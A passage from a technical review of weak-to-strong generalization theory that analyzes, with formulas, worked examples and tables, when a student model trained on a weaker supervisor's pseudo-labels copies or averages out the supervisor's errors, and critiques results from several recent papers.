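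Let V be the mean square of the supervisor error that comes from noise in its own training labels. For values of N that are large in absolute terms but a tiny share of d, Zeinalpour and Najafi find that the gain approaches (2 − α)V. One can recover this limit from the previous section's observation that a component the student cannot yet fit acts as noise (own derivation). The supervisor's noise-driven error covers far more directions than N labels can pin down, so the student escapes a direct copy of it, which saves V. But this student fits its labels exactly, unfitted component included, and with power-law variances the cost is (α − 1)V. The difference is (2 − α)V. The student also loses the part of the signal that N labels cannot convey, which gives

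gain ≈ (2 − α)V − c/N^(α − 1),

where c depends only on α. Setting the right-hand side to zero reproduces the threshold that Zeinalpour and Najafi derive for low noise when α is below 2. Above 2 both terms are negative. They prove that, for α up to 2.5 and sufficiently low noise, no fixed N gives a gain as d grows.

When N/d is fixed instead, there is a gain at every ratio below 1 if α is at most 2. If α is between 2 and about 2.41, there is a gain only when N/d exceeds a critical value. As N approaches d, the student loses mainly parts of the lowest-variance features. The supervisor's weights on those features are almost entirely error, so losing those parts helps.

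Their simulations used 400 features, a supervisor trained on 200 examples and 1,000 runs per setting.

| Decay α | Noise variance σ² | Values of N below 400 at which the student beat its supervisor on average |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 0.5 | about 18 and above |
| 1.8 | 2 | all |
| 2.2 | 0.5 | about 39 and above |
| 2.2 | 2 | 1 and 2, then about 30 and above |

In the last row, the noise is so strong that even a student with one or two labels benefits from ignoring most of what the supervisor learned. In all four settings, the gain shrinks to zero at N = 400. In this model, "too many" pseudo-labels means d or more, and the student then performs no better or worse than its supervisor.

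The loss (α − 1)V stays the same as N grows, and with still more labels the student copies the error itself. So the student is not averaging the error away, which would make the remaining loss fall in proportion to d_s/N.

### A penalty or an early stop

A student with plenty of labels can also fall short of exact copying if its training keeps the weights small. With equal-variance features and unlimited pseudo-labels, a ridge penalty multiplies every one of the supervisor's weights by the same factor k, between 0 and 1. The student's weight error is then kδ − (1 − k)β. If δ is at right angles to β, the risk is

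k²‖δ‖² + (1 − k)²‖β‖².

If ‖β‖² = 1 and ‖δ‖² = 0.2, the best factor is k = 5/6, which lowers the risk from 0.2 to 0.167 (own calculation). Of the remaining risk, 0.139 is copied supervisor error and 0.028 is lost signal. Most of the original error remains, and adding more labels will not remove it.

A student with N = 5d/6 labels and no penalty also keeps five-sixths of the supervisor's weights on average, but its expected risk is 0.333. The projection keeps some directions fully and drops others, and this variation adds k(1 − k)‖β + δ‖² to the risk, here 0.167. With equal-variance features, this added risk is why a penalty can produce a gain but a shortage of labels cannot.

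Uniform shrinkage helps only if the supervisor overshoots, meaning that the average of g times e is positive. For the best supervisor within a given feature space, this average is zero because the error is orthogonal to the prediction. For example, if the target is 2a and the best supervisor predicts a + b, its error is b − a, and multiplying the prediction by any factor below 1 moves it further from the target. Estimation error, however, makes unpenalized least squares overshoot on average.

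Moniri and Hassani (2025), in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, analyze this case for a supervisor and a student that both use ridge regression on the same equal-variance Gaussian features, in the limit where d, n and N grow in proportion. With the signal scaled to 1, the best penalty for the supervisor is σ²d/n. If the supervisor's penalty is at or above this value, no student penalty gives a gain. If it is below this value and N exceeds d, every sufficiently small positive student penalty gives a gain. When N is smaller than d, the student has already lost information, so its penalty has to fall within a window, and for some supervisors no such window exists. The student gains by correcting a fault in the supervisor's training that a better supervisor penalty would also have corrected. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization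 in Random Feature Ridge Regression*, find something similar for the rate at which error falls with more data. A student cannot improve on the rate of an optimally tuned supervisor, but it can always improve on the rate of a badly tuned one whose error comes mainly from variance.

When the features have unequal variances, a penalty can reduce misspecification error too. A penalty of size λ keeps a fraction v/(v + λ) of the supervisor's weight on a feature of variance v. If the student has the features a and b/10, which span the same S as a and b, it still copies a + b exactly without a penalty. With λ = 0.04, it keeps 96% of the a and 20% of the b, and its risk is 1.12, compared with the supervisor's 2. If a is rescaled instead of b, the same penalty keeps 20% of the a and 96% of the b, and the risk is 4.17 (own calculation). The penalty shrinks low-variance features most, whether they carry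 signal or error, so it helps only when the error is in those features.

Stopping training before the fit is complete, known as early stopping, has a similar effect. After training for time t by gradient descent in small steps from zero weights, the student has learned a fraction 1 − exp(−vt) of the supervisor's weight on a feature of variance v. With the features a and b/10, the student's risk starts at 4, drops to 1.02 at t = 5, then rises to 1.40 at t = 100 and 1.99 at t = 500, approaching the supervisor's 2 (own calculation). The student learns the useful part before the error, which is how the early-stopped students of Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues can beat a supervisor that is already the best its features allow. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) describes a similar pattern in a nonlinear student with abundant data, which corrects labels early in training and can get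 worse again with overtraining.

Burns and colleagues saw the same rise and fall in language models. When the student was much larger than its supervisor, its true accuracy often improved at first and then dropped well before it had seen all the training data once. On their language tasks, stopping when accuracy on the true labels peaked closed 15 percentage points more of the gap than training to the end. Those labels aren't available in practice, and stopping by the weak labels captured only about a third of that improvement. The timing also depended on the kind of error. When they put all the label errors on the longest prompts, an easy pattern to learn, students learned the errors much faster than they learned those of a weak model. When the errors were random, students often kept improving throughout training.

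## A supervisor trained on noisy labels, with features the student partly lacks

A student can copy all of its supervisor's errors if and only if it has all of the supervisor's features. Dong and colleagues calculate how much a student that lacks some features copies when the supervisor's errors come mainly from noise in its own training labels. They say that in this setting the student can treat the supervisor's error as independent label noise. That description fits one part of the error, and their formula gives the size of that part.

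### Setting and result

The supervisor has d_w linearly independent features and the student has d_s. Dong and colleagues call d_w and d_s intrinsic dimensions. A pretrained network may output thousands of numbers per input, but the information relevant to a task often lies in far fewer directions. As before, least squares fits the supervisor to n labels with noise variance σ², and the student to N pseudo-labels on new inputs.

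Here ρ_w is the mean square of the supervisor's misspecification error, and ρ_s = ‖Qf‖² is the student's. Dong and colleagues call these approximation errors and assume that their sum is much smaller than σ².

They divide each model's risk into variance, the part due to the label noise z, and bias, which covers everything else. With Gaussian features and n larger than d_w + 1, the variances are

supervisor: σ²d_w/(n − d_w − 1)

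student: σ²/(n − d_w − 1) × [d_sw + (d_s/N)(d_w − d_sw)].

The new quantity, the correlation dimension d_sw, measures how much the two feature spaces overlap. More pseudo-labels shrink the second term in the bracket and leave the first unchanged.

### The overlap of two feature spaces

Whitening replaces a model's features with combinations of them that are uncorrelated and have variance 1. It changes neither the feature space nor the least-squares predictions. Let ψ₁, ψ₂, … be the supervisor's d_w whitened features, and let P again be the projection onto the student's feature space S. Then

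d_sw = ‖Pψ₁‖² + ‖Pψ₂‖² + … .

Each term lies between 0, for a feature uncorrelated with everything the student has, and 1, for a feature the student can express. If the two models share some features and all their other features are uncorrelated, d_sw is the number of shared features. It cannot exceed d_s or d_w. Dong and colleagues define it with matrices of eigenvectors, which gives the same number under their assumptions. Their introduction describes it as a sum of cosines of angles between the two spaces, but the formal definition uses squared cosines, which the derivation requires.

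In the two-feature example, the supervisor's whitened feature is (a + b)/√2. Its projection onto the student's only feature, a, is a/√2, which has mean square ½, so d_sw = ½. The two feature spaces are lines that meet only at the zero function, yet the student copies half of the supervisor's estimation error, measured in mean square. For example, if the supervisor's error is 0.1(a + b), with mean square 0.02, the student copies 0.1a, with mean square 0.01 (own calculation). In their abstract, Dong and colleagues place the inherited variance in the intersection of the two spaces. That is literally true only if every direction is either common to both models or orthogonal to the other model's space.

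The overlap also has a lower limit. If both models can express a nonzero target exactly, the target lies in both feature spaces, so d_sw is at least 1. If d_sw is 0, then ρ_w + ρ_s is at least ‖f‖², the mean square of the whole target (own derivation). In their conference slides, Dong and colleagues illustrate low overlap with an example of identifying a car's make, where the student uses the logo and the supervisor uses the rest of the design. If the logo and the rest of the design each predict the make well, they must be correlated through the make, though they may have little else in common.

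### Deriving the formula

The label noise disturbs the weights that the supervisor learns. For a given set of training inputs, the weight errors on the whitened features have covariance σ²(Σψψᵀ)⁻¹. Averaged over Gaussian inputs, this is κ times the identity matrix, where

κ = σ²/(n − d_w − 1).

The weight errors are therefore isotropic, with the same variance κ in every direction of the whitened feature space and no correlation between orthogonal directions. Adding up the variance over the d_w directions gives the supervisor's variance, κd_w.

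The supervisor's error, as a function of the input, is η₁ψ₁ + η₂ψ₂ + …, where the η's are the weight errors. The student copies the projection of this error onto S. Because the η's are uncorrelated, the products of different terms average to zero, and the expected mean square of the copied part is κ(‖Pψ₁‖² + ‖Pψ₂‖² + …) = κd_sw. The student therefore copies a share d_sw/d_w of the supervisor's variance.

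The remaining error, κ(d_w − d_sw), lies outside S. On the N pseudo-labelled inputs, it produces a vector of N residuals. Least squares projects this vector onto the d_s-dimensional space of predictions the student can make on those inputs. If the residuals are independent of the student's features, the projection keeps an average fraction d_s/N of the vector's squared length. This adds κ(d_w − d_sw)d_s/N, the last term of the formula.

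The formula gives the average copied share over possible supervisors, and the share for a single supervisor varies around it by chance. With d_w = 200 and 10 common features, the average is 5% and the standard deviation is about 2 percentage points (own calculation).

The rest of the estimation error comes from the part of the target that the supervisor cannot express, and it divides in the same way. When the features are jointly Gaussian, replacing σ² with σ² + ρ_w in the student's formula gives the full estimation error (own derivation). Dong and colleagues only bound this extra term.

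### How much of the supervisor's variance remains

Their synthetic experiments use d_w = 200 and d_s = 100. The table gives the student's variance as a percentage of the supervisor's. I calculated these percentages from the formula.

| Overlap d_sw | N = 200 | N = 1,000 | N = 10,000 | Unlimited N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, equivalent to independent noise | 50% | 10% | 1% | 0% |
| 10 | 52.5% | 14.5% | 6.0% | 5% |
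| 50 | 62.5% | 32.5% | 25.8% | 25% |
| 90 | 72.5% | 50.5% | 45.6% | 45% |

At N = 200, the student with overlap 10 is hard to distinguish from one that receives independent noise. At N = 10,000, it has six times as much variance left as the student with independent noise, and nearly all of that variance is copied. So whether estimation error "acts as noise" depends on the number of pseudo-labels as well as on the features. The copied and averaged parts of the variance are equal when N = d_s(d_w − d_sw)/d_sw, which is 1,900 for overlap 10 and 122 for overlap 90. Well above that number, adding pseudo-labels reduces the variance very little.

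Low overlap can make pseudo-labels better than true ones. Training the student's features directly on the n = 1,000 noisy labels used to train the supervisor gives a variance of σ² × 100/899, or 0.111σ². With 10,000 pseudo-labels, the variance is 0.015σ² at overlap 10, about a seventh of that, and 0.114σ² at overlap 90, slightly more than with direct training (own calculation).

A student trained directly on the noisy labels fits noise in all 100 of its directions. The supervisor can express only 10 of those directions, so a student trained on its pseudo-labels learns almost no signal or noise in the other 90. This filtering helps if the target lies in the 10 shared directions and hurts otherwise.

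A ridge penalty on both models does not change the role of N. In their slides, Dong and colleagues gave a bound for this case that depended on the product nN, which implied that enough pseudo-labels alone could bring the student's risk close to zero. A later version of their paper corrects the theorem so that N affects only a secondary term, and they state that increasing N cannot remove the leading term inherited from the supervisor. The correction agrees with the geometry of the unpenalized case, where the student copies Pe in full at every N.

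### When the noise reading is exact

Qe acts as independent noise for the student only if it is independent of the student's features, not merely uncorrelated with them. The two conditions are equivalent when both models' features are jointly Gaussian, so in that case treating Qe as independent noise is exact. It is not enough for each model's features to be Gaussian separately.

Dong and colleagues also give a version for sub-Gaussian features, whose extreme values are about as rare as a Gaussian's. This version needs a small-ball condition, which means that no weighted combination of the whitened features is close to zero too often. Without such a condition, a training sample could leave some direction nearly undetermined, and the expected weight error could be infinite. The result keeps the shape of the formula,

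student's variance ≤ constant × (σ²/n) × [d_sw + (d_s/N)(d_w − d_sw)],

for n large enough compared with d_w. The constant that their proof supplies is at least 130,000 (own calculation from their expression), whereas for Gaussian features the correct factor is close to 1 when n is large. The bound is therefore useful for how the variance scales with n, N and the overlap. It cannot establish by itself that a student beats its supervisor.

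Their proof has a gap here. They treat residuals that are uncorrelated with the student's features as independent of them, and claim that this step does not need Gaussian features. A small example shows that it does. Let the supervisor's only feature be b, which is normal, and the student's only feature be |b| minus its mean. Both are sub-Gaussian, and they are uncorrelated, so d_sw = 0. But the supervisor's error is largest where b is far from zero, and many of those inputs also influence the student's fit the most. For large N, the supervisor's error therefore adds three times as much to the student's error as the formula implies (own calculation). When N is well above d_s, the bound still holds with a different constant, because sub-Gaussian features limit how much this overlap between large errors and influential inputs can matter (own derivation). Without Gaussian features, though, treating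 the supervisor's error as independent label noise is only an approximation.

Dong and colleagues also assume that the covariance between the two models' features equals Σ_s^{1/2}Σ_w^{1/2}, where Σ_s and Σ_w are the covariance matrices of the student's and the supervisor's features. In effect, both models mix the same uncorrelated variables, in matching coordinates. This assumption does not make the theorem less general, because rotating a model's features leaves its least-squares predictions unchanged, and with enough coordinates one can always rotate the two sets so that the assumption holds (own derivation). It does matter when measuring the overlap of two real networks, because their coordinates do not come matched.

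Dong and colleagues measure the student's risk on the same N inputs that were pseudo-labelled. On new inputs, the factor d_s/N becomes d_s/(N − d_s − 1), as in the earlier calculation for a fixed residual. At N = 10,000 the factor rises only from 1% to 1.01%. At N = 150 the student keeps two thirds of the averaged part by their measure, but its error on new inputs is about twice that part (own calculation). By their measure the student's variance never exceeds the supervisor's, so the earlier minimum of 2d_s + 1 pseudo-labels for a gain does not appear.

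### Synthetic experiments

Dong and colleagues tested the formula on inputs with 20,000 independent normal coordinates. The target used the first 300, with coordinate i scaled to variance 1/i. The student had the first 100 coordinates, and the supervisor had a block of 200 consecutive coordinates. They moved this block along the list so that its overlap with the student's coordinates was 10, 50 or 90. The error bars show the standard deviation over 40 runs.

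With σ² = 0.01, the measured risks followed the predictions. At overlap 10, with a moderate n and a large enough N, the student beat both its supervisor and direct training on the n true labels. At larger n, direct training beat the student. At overlap 90, the student still beat its supervisor but not direct training. The student also closed more of the gap between its supervisor and a model with the student's features trained on n + N true labels when the overlap was lower.

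When they lowered σ² to 0.0004, about the same as ρ_w + ρ_s, the student could fail to beat the supervisor. This can happen because the gain is ‖Qe‖² − ‖Qf‖², and the estimation error in Qe shrinks as n grows while ‖Qf‖² stays at about 0.00005 in their design. For overlap 10 and N = 10,000, the gain should turn negative near n = 2,500 when σ² = 0.0004, but only near n = 37,000 when σ² = 0.01 (own calculation).

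The experiment is a weaker test of capable models than its small approximation errors suggest. The target's weights form a random unit vector over all 20,000 coordinates, of which only 300 count, so the target's mean square is only about 0.0003 on average. At overlap 10, the supervisor has coordinates 91 to 290 and can express about a fifth of that. Its approximation error is small compared with the noise only because the target is small. With σ² = 0.01 and n = 1,000, the supervisor's variance is about 0.0025, eight times the risk of a model that always predicts zero (own calculation).

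The variance formula does not contain the target, so none of this counts against it, and the agreement over 40 runs is good evidence for it. But a student's gain over a supervisor that would do better by predicting zero is weak evidence about what happens when both models can do the task.

### Age estimation from photographs

Dong and colleagues ran a test on real data using UTKFace, a set of 23,708 face photographs labelled with ages up to 116, and set aside 3,708 images for testing. The student was a linear layer on features from CLIP ViT-B/32, a network trained to match images with text. The supervisors were linear layers on features from five ResNets, an older family of image-recognition networks. Every linear layer used a ridge penalty of only 10⁻⁶, and the results cover 10 runs.

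They estimated the intrinsic dimension by counting the directions that account for 99% of the features' total variance, which gave 443 of 768 for CLIP. To compute the overlap, they had to compare eigenvectors from networks with different coordinates, so they matched the coordinates with a random matrix. The last column of the table shows the overlap expected between two unrelated random subspaces of the same dimensions, with the longer feature list cut to the length of the shorter (own calculation).

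| Supervisor | Number of features | d_w | Reported d_sw | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 512 | 194 | 167.6 | 167.9 |
| ResNet34 | 512 | 150 | 130.0 | 129.8 |
| ResNet50 | 2,048 | 522 | 301.1 | 301.1 |
| ResNet101 | 2,048 | 615 | 354.5 | 354.7 |
| ResNet152 | 2,048 | 589 | 339.9 | 339.7 |

The match is expected because a uniformly random rotation between the two sets of coordinates erases any relation between them and makes the result depend only on the dimensions. The reported overlaps therefore contain no information about whether CLIP and a ResNet respond to the same things in a face. One could measure that by correlating the two networks' whitened features across the same photographs and summing the squared correlations.

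The students of ResNet50, ResNet101 and ResNet152 did better relative to their supervisors than those of ResNet18 and ResNet34. Dong and colleagues conclude that a student dimension below the supervisor's helps, and that a low d_sw/d_w also helps. But d_sw/d_w is 0.58 for all three larger networks, whose dimensions are above 443, and 0.86 for ResNet18 and 0.87 for ResNet34, whose dimensions are below 443. Because both factors divide the networks into the same two groups, the experiment can't separate their effects from each other or from those of other differences between small and large ResNets.

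The same problem affects their test on ColoredMNIST, a set of coloured handwritten digits. They report an overlap of 7.07 for a supervisor with 512 features and 1.74 for one with 2,048. The overlap is about a quarter as large for the supervisor with four times as many features.

In another test on the photographs, which does not depend on the overlap, Dong and colleagues added random noise to the training ages. The student's relative performance improved as the noise increased. This fits the theory, because added noise raises only the variance. The improvement also suggests that variance was not the only error in the original data. If it had been, more noise would have multiplied every model's error by the same factor, and the student would have closed the same share of the gap (own observation). The student evidently removed error caused by noise more effectively than the other errors.

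As expected, additional pseudo-labels helped less and less, and the student's relative performance fell as n grew, even though its absolute error kept falling. A supervisor trained on many labels has little estimation error left for the student to average out.

### The bound on bias

Everything exact in the theorem concerns variance. For bias, Dong and colleagues prove only that

student's bias ≤ supervisor's bias + ρ_s.

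The proof uses the same orthogonal decomposition as the gain formula. Projecting the supervisor's deviation from the target cannot make it longer, and the part of the target that the student cannot express adds at most ρ_s.

An upper bound of this kind would hold whether the student averaged the misspecification error away or copied all of it. When ρ_s = 0, it guarantees that the bias gets no worse. Dong and colleagues add that the student's bias is strictly lower if d_s is also below d_w and the supervisor's approximation error is not negligible. Their definition of bias includes some estimation error, and the improvement can come from that alone, so it does not show that misspecification error averages out.

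For example, suppose the target is a, the supervisor has two other independent features, b and c, and the student has only a (own calculation). The student can express the target perfectly, and d_s = 1 is below d_w = 2. With unlimited training data, the supervisor predicts zero everywhere because neither b nor c is correlated with a. Its error is −a, which lies entirely in the student's space, so the student also learns to predict zero, and both models have a risk of 1. With finite n, the supervisor also puts small weights on b and c by chance, and the student averages those away, which lowers its bias slightly. The full misspecification error −a remains, however many pseudo-labels the student gets.

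## A supervisor that lacks features the task needs

In the last example, none of the supervisor's features was correlated with the target, and the student learned nothing either. Most supervisors can express at least part of the target. To see what happens to the rest, give the supervisor unlimited training data, which removes its estimation error. Let P_w be the projection onto the supervisor's feature space. The supervisor then predicts g = P_w f, the best fit its features allow, and its error is

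e = −(I − P_w)f.

This is the part of the target that the supervisor cannot express, with a minus sign because the prediction leaves it out. A student that can express f and has unlimited pseudo-labels misses the target only by the copied part,

Pe = −P(I − P_w)f.

### Why missing features don't act like noise

Independent label noise is uncorrelated with the target. So is the estimation error that label noise causes, on average over training sets. Misspecification error is always correlated with the target. Since e = g − f, the target is g − e, and a best fit is uncorrelated with its own error, so

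⟨f, e⟩ = ⟨g, e⟩ − ⟨e, e⟩ = −‖e‖².

Write R for the supervisor's risk ‖e‖². The component of e along f is then −(R/‖f‖²)f, with a mean square of R²/‖f‖². If S contains f, it also contains this component, and the student copies it whatever other features it has. Therefore (own derivation)

student's risk ≥ R²/‖f‖².

More pseudo-labels cannot bring the student's risk below this floor. The risk reaches the floor only if e is uncorrelated with every function in S that is uncorrelated with f. In the earlier example with f = 2a and g = a + b, the floor is 2²/4 = 1, which equals the risk of the student whose only feature is a. The bias bound of Dong and colleagues shows that such a student's risk is at most R.

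### One supervisor, two students

Take f = 0.8a + 0.6b, where a and b are independent standard normal features, so ‖f‖² = 1. (All calculations for this example are the report's own.) A supervisor with only the feature a learns 0.8a, so its error is −0.6b and its risk is 0.36.

A student with both a and b has all the supervisor's features, so it copies 0.8a exactly and also has a risk of 0.36. It gives b no weight because the labels don't depend on b.

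A student whose only feature is f learns 0.64f from unlimited labels, because the average of g times f is 0.64. It misses the target by 0.36f, so its risk is 0.36² = 0.1296, which is the floor. The remaining 0.2304 of the supervisor's risk averages out as the number of labels grows. With N labels, the student's expected risk is 0.1296 + 0.2304/(N − 2).

| Labels | Student with a and b | Student with only f |
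|---|---|---|
| The supervisor's, 0.8a | 0.36 | 0.1296 + 0.2304/(N − 2) |
| Correct labels plus independent noise of variance 0.36 | 0.72/(N − 3) | 0.36/(N − 2) |

Both rows have labels with the same mean squared error. In the second row, either student's risk goes to zero.

The student with only f does better because it cannot use a without b. The student learns from the labels that a matters, so it puts weight on f, which contains a and b in the right proportion. All the information about b was already in the student's feature, as one might hope for in a model with good pretraining, and none came from the supervisor.

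The factor 0.64 is the supervisor's average prediction on inputs whose target is 1. It is below 1 because b contributes to the target and the supervisor ignores b, even though the target does average 1 on inputs where the supervisor predicts 1. A student with only the feature f learns the supervisor's average prediction for each target value, so its predictions are proportional to the target but too small. One exact target value would be enough to correct the scale. The floor applies to squared error but not to classification by sign, where this student would make no mistakes and the supervisor would get about 20% of the signs wrong.

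### The quadratic floor

Medvedev and colleagues prove a similar bound that does not require the student to express the target. For a target with mean square 1,

student's risk ≥ ¼(√(1 + 3R) − √(1 − R))² ≥ ¾R².

Their condition is that each model is "shrinking-optimal" for its training labels, meaning that multiplying its predictions by a factor between 0 and 1 would not bring them closer to those labels. A best-fit supervisor satisfies this, and so does a student trained on the whole population by gradient descent, no matter when training stops. For their random-feature networks, the bound holds with any activation function and any number of supervisor features.

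For projections, the formula can be derived geometrically (own derivation). By Thales' theorem, the projection of g onto any feature space lies on the sphere whose diameter is the line from 0 to g. Its centre is g/2 and its radius is ½√(1 − R). The distance from f to the centre is ½√(1 + 3R), so subtracting the radius gives the smallest distance from f that any student can reach. A student that also shrinks its predictions ends up inside the sphere, so it cannot get closer to f than this minimum.

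In the example, this lower limit is 0.103 instead of 0.1296. A student reaches it if its only feature is about 0.88a + 0.47b, which lies between the supervisor's feature and the target. Being unable to express f adds 0.023 to this student's error, but copying the supervisor's error adds only 0.080. Having exactly the right feature is therefore not quite optimal when the labels come from a misspecified supervisor (own calculation).

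The two limits are close for good supervisors. The factor of ¾ applies only at R = 2/3, and for small R the bound is nearly R². A supervisor with a risk of 0.1 could have a student with a risk of 0.009. If the supervisor's risk is 0.9, compared with 1 for always predicting zero, no student can have a risk below 0.65 (own calculation). Medvedev and colleagues conclude that a student in this model cannot improve much on a supervisor that has barely learned the task.

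A chain of students, each trained on the predictions of the one before, can reach a lower risk than a single student, but only if someone can supply features that lead towards the target. Medvedev and colleagues show that the last student's risk is still at least (1 − √(1 − R))², which is at least R²/4, because neither projecting nor shrinking can increase the mean square of a prediction, which starts at 1 − R. In the example, the last student's risk therefore cannot be below 0.04. Suppose an intermediate student has one feature halfway in angle between a and f, and the final student has f. The final student then learns 0.72f and has a risk of 0.078, compared with 0.1296 without the intermediate student. As more intermediate students are added, with their features evenly spaced in angle, the risk approaches 0.04 (own calculation).

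Oliveira and Paquette obtain the floor R² for students with unlimited random features, at every stopping time and for every target with mean square 1. Their result concerns "deterministic equivalents", formulas that approximate the two risks in high dimension. They also show that a student with ReLU features can attain the floor up to a constant factor if the inputs are spread evenly over a sphere, the stopping time is suitable, and the target is a single spherical harmonic, the counterpart on a sphere of a wave with one frequency. For the actual networks, this result depends on a Gaussian universality assumption that they support with simulations but do not prove. The student in their model has the features to copy the supervisor exactly, so the whole improvement comes from early stopping. The early-stopped student in the section on nested features is a small example of this. Its risk fell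 to 1.02, just above the floor of 1, before rising again.

None of this applies once a supervisor has fitted enough noise to make its predictions too large. According to *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression*, a student's error can fall at the best possible rate as data increases, even when its supervisor's error does not fall at all. This could not happen with a best-fit supervisor, because a constant R implies a constant floor on the student's error. Fitted noise can remove this floor because predictions that are too large violate the condition of Medvedev and colleagues (own observation).

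### Measuring what the student will copy

Whether a student's error is near the floor or near its supervisor's error depends on P(I − P_w)f, the part of the target that the supervisor cannot learn but the student can. Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, estimate the size of this part for real models. They train one student on the supervisor's labels and an otherwise identical one on true labels, and define the prediction gap as the mean squared difference between their predictions. For least squares with unlimited data, this gap equals ‖P(I − P_w)f‖².

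Their main theorem gives essentially the same expression in a wider setting that includes ridge penalties and models with more features than examples. It replaces each projection with a softened version that keeps a fraction v/(v + λ) of the component along a direction with variance v, where λ combines the explicit penalty with an implicit one. The theorem assumes that each model's features divide into a "principal" part, whose statistics the training sample reflects accurately, and a remainder that hardly affects predictions on new inputs. The supervisor's estimation error is then negligible, and its risk comes from its missing features and any shrinkage.

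The remainder can still have a large effect on the training inputs. Xue and colleagues give an example with a target y of variance 1 and a supervisor whose main feature is √η·y + √(1 − η)·ζ, where ζ is independent noise and η is between 0 and 1. The student's main feature is y. Both models also have a very large number of tiny noise features. The student can combine its tiny features to match every training label, including the mistakes, but these features contribute almost nothing on new inputs. The supervisor's risk is 1 − η and the student's is (1 − η)². With η = 0.6, the supervisor's risk is 0.4 and the student's is 0.16, even though the student fits the supervisor's training labels almost perfectly. The case η = 0.64 has the same geometry as the example with f = 0.8a + 0.6b. A student can therefore reproduce its training labels without copying the supervisor, so testing for copying requires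 new inputs.

To predict students' results without true labels, Xue and colleagues bound the prediction gap from above using the largest factor by which P(I − P_w) can stretch any set of labels. A variant using P(I − P_w)P is tighter when the student would do well on true labels. For the student with only f, the first bound is 0.36, which would mean no improvement over the supervisor, and the second is 0.1296, the correct value (own calculation).

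| Student | Supervisors | Tasks | Trained part |
|---|---|---|---|
| MolBERT | 150 small transformers | three molecular properties | final linear layer |
| NV-Embed-v2, a text-embedding model | 22 other embedding models | language tasks | final linear layer |
| Qwen-7B | 28 smaller language models | language tasks | whole model |

Xue and colleagues report a strong correlation between the measure and the student's error in all three experiments. In the molecular experiment, the measure distinguished between supervisors more finely than model size did. Among language models with at most 8,000 activation dimensions, the number of dimensions predicted the student's error poorly. The correlation in the third experiment is the most surprising, because fine-tuning a whole model changes its features and the theory assumes they are fixed.

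With exact projections, both bounds would be useless for any student that has more independent features than its supervisor. The student's feature space would then contain a function that the supervisor misses completely, so the stretching factor would be 1 for every such supervisor (own observation). In practice, the factor differs between supervisors because of the softening and a cutoff that discards low-variance directions, and the experimenter has to choose both. For the language models, Xue and colleagues used activations from all layers as the features, having found that the last layer alone worked less well. They also predict the student's error, not the gain. The student stays the same within each experiment, so some of the correlation may reflect that better supervisors have better students.

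### Missing features under gradient descent

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Strong Model?*, study linear models trained with a single pass of stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the weights after each example. They first compare the best student trained on an optimal supervisor's labels with the best student trained on true labels. The student trained on the supervisor's labels has a higher risk, and even unlimited data cannot remove the difference, which is again ‖P(I − P_w)f‖², apart from a factor of ½ in their definition of risk.

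They conclude that efficient transfer requires this quantity to be negligible. For a student that can express the target, the quadratic floor makes this requirement hard to meet. The quantity is then exactly zero only if the supervisor has no error (own observation). If a misspecified supervisor's labels are as good as true labels for some student, that student also lacks something the task needs.

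For finite data, they bound the student's excess risk, meaning its risk beyond that of the best model with the same features, by a sum of three parts:

- **Propagated supervisor error.** This is the supervisor's estimation error. The student copies it one for one in the directions it has learned and strongly dampens it in the others. Which directions those are depends on their variance, the step size and the number of pseudo-labels.
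- **Student optimization error.** This comes from the student's own training and can shrink to zero with more pseudo-labels.
- **Alignment bias.** This contains the supervisor's missing features, as far as they fall in directions the student has learned, and the parts of the target that the student has not learned.

The bound is loose for a nearly complete supervisor because it includes the root mean square of the missing features times a constant, whereas the exact ceiling includes their mean square. If the missing part has a mean square of 0.01, the corresponding term in the bound is 0.1 times the constant.

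Missing features also slow down the supervisor's own training, as the middle term in Dong and colleagues' formula for the supervisor's error showed for least squares. Wu and colleagues find the same under gradient descent, where a model with missing features learns as if its labels had an effective noise variance of

σ² + ‖(I − P_w)f‖²,

where the second term is the mean square of whatever the model cannot express. In the example, a supervisor with only the feature a faces effective noise of variance 0.36 even if every target value in its training set is exact. This adds estimation error to the permanent cost of lacking b.

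Wu and colleagues also prove that a student can outperform its supervisor given enough pseudo-labels, but they assume that both models can express everything relevant to the task. This assumption makes the ceiling zero. The gain comes entirely from dampening the supervisor's estimation error, so the theorem doesn't show that a student can outperform a supervisor that lacks a necessary feature.

### How many features and labels produce a gain

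The student with f as its only feature was an extreme case. Case II in Zeinalpour and Najafi gives both models random features and shows when the student outperforms the supervisor. Inputs have p independent normal coordinates, and the target depends only on the first k, which have variance 1. The other p − k have a small variance, chosen so that their total variance stays fixed as p grows. The supervisor has N_T features, each a random weighted sum of all p coordinates, and learns from unlimited noise-free data, so its error comes entirely from misspecification. The student has N_S random features, drawn independently of the supervisor's, and learns from N pseudo-labels. Neither model uses a penalty or early stopping.

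Every random feature mixes relevant and irrelevant coordinates. The supervisor therefore cannot use the relevant ones without also putting some weight on the irrelevant ones. The student's features mix the coordinates differently, which gives it a chance to average out some of that weight. If N and N_S both exceed p, the student can express any weighted sum of the coordinates and copies the supervisor exactly. If either is below k, the student loses too much of the target and does worse than the supervisor. (These conditions and the following ones are limits for large p with fixed ratios between the quantities.)

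When N_S is below p and there are more labels than features, let M = k − N_T if the supervisor has fewer than k features, and

M = (p − k)(N_T − k)/(p − N_T)

if it has more. In these terms, the theorem by Zeinalpour and Najafi says that the student has a gain exactly when

N_S > k + M and N > 2N_S × (N_S − k)/(N_S − k − M).

The factor 2N_S resembles the threshold for a student that can express the target, which needs more than 2d_s + 1 labels for a gain. The fraction after 2N_S raises the number of labels needed because a random-feature student cannot express the target perfectly either (own observation). The first condition always requires the student to have more features than the supervisor, sometimes many more. With p = 400 and k = 20, the student needs more than 121 features if the supervisor has 100, and more than 362 if the supervisor has 200. If the supervisor's number of features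 N_T is at least (p + k)/2 = 210, no student with fewer than p features has a gain (own calculation).

When there are fewer labels than features, the filtering comes from the shortage of labels, as it did for two models with identical features. The number of labels then has to fall within a limited range, while extra features only help. The table gives the predictions for p = 400, k = 20 and N_T = 16, a setting that Zeinalpour and Najafi simulated (own calculation from their formulas).

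| Held fixed | Student better than supervisor | Student worse than supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| 320 student features | 45 to 143 labels, or at least 649 | up to 44 labels, or 144 to 648 |
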